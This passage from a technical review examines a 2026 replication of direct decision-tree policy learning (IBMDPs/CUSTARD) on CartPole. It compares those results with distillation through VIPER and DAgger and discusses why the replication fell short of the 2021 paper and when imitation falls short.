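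Better fitting or more data can't fix this. The result is the 2021 paper's strongest evidence for learning trees directly, but it comes from a task that Topin and colleagues designed so that pruning the best large tree would not produce the best small one. It doesn't show how often real tasks have this property.

### The 2026 CartPole experiments

Kohler and colleagues used the same limits on CartPole's features as the 2021 paper and again aimed for trees of depth 2 or less. Where the paper left a setting open, they tried several values. They also tried both p = 2 and p = 3, and query rewards of both +0.01 and the original −0.01. This gave 48 combinations for modified DQN and 24 for modified PPO, with 20 runs each. They extracted trees throughout training and tested each one on 100 episodes of ordinary CartPole.

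For comparison, they trained standard DQN and PPO on CartPole and distilled the resulting policies into trees. They used both VIPER and DAgger for the DQN policies, but only DAgger for the PPO policies.

| Method | Mean return, best settings | Best single tree | Most common tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified PPO | 139 | 175 | 12 |
| Modified DQN | 53 | 160 | 9.5 |

The most common trees built by reinforcement learning were trivial, repeating a single push or query forever. A typical distilled tree scored 185, and the best, from VIPER with a DQN expert, scored a perfect 200.

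The best tree PPO produced in 20 runs has a single test, which pushes left if the pole's angular velocity is at most 0 and right otherwise. Distillation routinely produced essentially the same tree, with a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.

DQN's best tree tests the angular velocity against 0.467 and then against −0.16, but the first test never changes the action. The agent pushes left at or below −0.16 and right otherwise. VIPER's best tree uses its second test better. It pushes right if the angular velocity is above 0.539, and otherwise pushes in the direction the pole is leaning.

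The larger difference is in reliability. Distilled trees were very similar from run to run, often differing only in the threshold at the root, so distillation rarely needs a second attempt. The direct methods produced a mixture of very good and very bad trees. If every PPO run had produced a tree scoring either about 175 or about 12, a mean of 139 would imply that a little over three-quarters scored about 175. Someone who trained five times and kept the best tree would then rarely end up with a bad one. But 139 is the best average among 24 combinations of settings, so it probably overstates how well PPO usually does.

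### Why do the two CartPole results disagree?

PPO averaged 199 in 2021, but with p = 3 and the original penalty of −0.01, the highest average in 2026 was 119. For DQN, the corresponding figures are 199 and 24.

The training budget could explain much of the DQN gap. Topin and colleagues trained DQN for a million episodes, while Kohler and colleagues trained it for a million steps. Even the trivial trees keep the pole up for about ten steps, so a million episodes is at least ten million steps, and several hundred million if most episodes last to the end.

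The shorter run also left little time for exploration. The share of random actions fell to 5% over the first 100,000 steps, and the agent collected random data for 100,000 steps before it began to learn. If both periods started at the first step, the agent had almost stopped exploring by the time learning began. Standard DQN also had trouble learning CartPole in these experiments, even without any queries, so the modified version's poor score is weak evidence about IBMDPs.

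The PPO result is harder to explain. Kohler and colleagues trained PPO for 4 million steps, slightly more than the 2021 maximum of 3.2 million, and could closely match the published settings. Standard PPO learned CartPole perfectly within a few thousand steps, so neither the task nor the basic algorithm was the problem.

Topin and colleagues do not say which activation function (the nonlinear step between a network's layers) they used. Kohler and colleagues tried the two most common ones and did not come close to the original result with either.

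The other uncertainty is how the 2021 paper limited tree depth. It proposes forbidding further queries, but only when introducing the PotholeWorld test, and it does not say what it did for CartPole. Kohler and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that the paper leaves out how it controlled depth. Rather than forbid extra queries, they penalised them or ended the episode, and they also ran some tests without a limit.

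Ending the episode could make early learning much harder. With p = 3, the agent can choose from 12 queries and two pushes, so a random agent has a 63% chance of making three queries before its first push. If the third query in a row ends the episode, the agent makes about 0.6 pushes per episode, and the pole almost never falls. Forbidding that query instead would force the agent to push at least once every three actions. Still, the five best DQN combinations all ended the episode this way, so the other two options were evidently no easier for DQN. Nobody has tested whether forbidding queries would restore the 2021 results.

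The query reward also made some difference. The best combination for each algorithm used +0.01, whereas the original reward was negative. A small bonus removes the early incentive to skip queries, which may be why it helped.

Distillation also did slightly worse in 2026 than in 2021. VIPER could use up to 200,000 samples in 2021 and scored 200 in all 50 trials, whereas Kohler and colleagues fitted their trees to 10,000 samples. A small part of the gap for CUSTARD may therefore also come from differences unrelated to IBMDPs.

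Kohler and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on PrereqWorld or PotholeWorld, and did not test episodic control, which had the best results in 2021. Their CartPole trees had a maximum depth of 2, so they also could not test whether CUSTARD produces smaller trees. They believe theirs is the first proper benchmark of the method since 2021. Their own 2023 tests covered only classification, and no separate group appears to have published a proper benchmark.

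### When a perfect expert is a poor teacher

Distillation can also fail, as in the tie-breaking problem on the two-by-two grid. Kohler and colleagues measured this problem by training Q-learning for 10,000 steps, 100 times with each of two tie-breaking rules, and then copying the policies with DAgger and VIPER. One rule picked the first action in a fixed list, and the other picked at random. Q-learning consistently found an optimal policy with both rules.

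With the fixed list, however, the most likely expert went left in the goal cell and so used three actions, while a one-test tree can use only two. A tree that copies the wrong two can be much worse than the expert. For example, if the tree goes right when x ≤ 1 and left otherwise, an agent that starts in the top row will move back and forth between that row's two cells forever. This tree's average return is 49.75, about half of the 99.00 that a perfect one-test tree earns.

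Breaking ties at random mostly fixed the problem, and VIPER then found a perfect tree almost every time. VIPER's weights should help even without this change, because exact Q-values would give the goal cell a weight of zero and VIPER would ignore the expert's action there. After only 10,000 steps, though, the estimates may still have been uneven enough to give the goal cell some weight.

Random tie-breaking helped on the grid but probably made VIPER's trees larger on PrereqWorld. In both tasks, the expert's choice between equally good actions affects the tree but not the return. A distillation method that accepted any equally good action as correct would avoid both problems.

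It would not help on PotholeWorld under a tight depth limit, where lane one is worse than the expert's choice in every state and is right only because the tree is too small to copy the expert.

### Is imitation the better choice?

Kohler and colleagues conclude that trying to overcome partial observability looks like a bad research direction. They recommend focusing on imitation, which has worked well in practice for years, or on trees whose structure is fixed in advance, such as the gradient-trained trees in Marton's *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026).

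For CartPole this is good advice. Distillation gave better trees, gave them more consistently, and needed no search over query rewards or depth controls.

But CartPole is an easy task to imitate. A tree with one test scores 185 out of 200, so a small tree can closely imitate an expert that balances the pole well. The case for learning trees directly rests on tasks where no small tree can do this, and the 2026 experiments include no control task of that kind. The grid comes closest, but changing how ties were broken was enough to make imitation work there.

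VIPER is reliable, but Vos and Verwer found that its trees don't give the best possible return for their size, even though they are much smaller than DAgger's. A direct method could therefore do better, though it need not be CUSTARD.

It can be hard to tell whether imitation is limiting a tree's performance. A small tree that earns much less than its expert may be a bad copy, or it may be as good as a tree of that size can be. On PotholeWorld, the depth-2 tree described above earns 3.6 less than a perfect driver even though it doesn't imitate one. When the task is small and a complete model of it is available, Vos and Verwer's solver can find the best tree of a given depth for comparison. Otherwise, the user can only compare the distilled tree with trees from other methods, such as CUSTARD.
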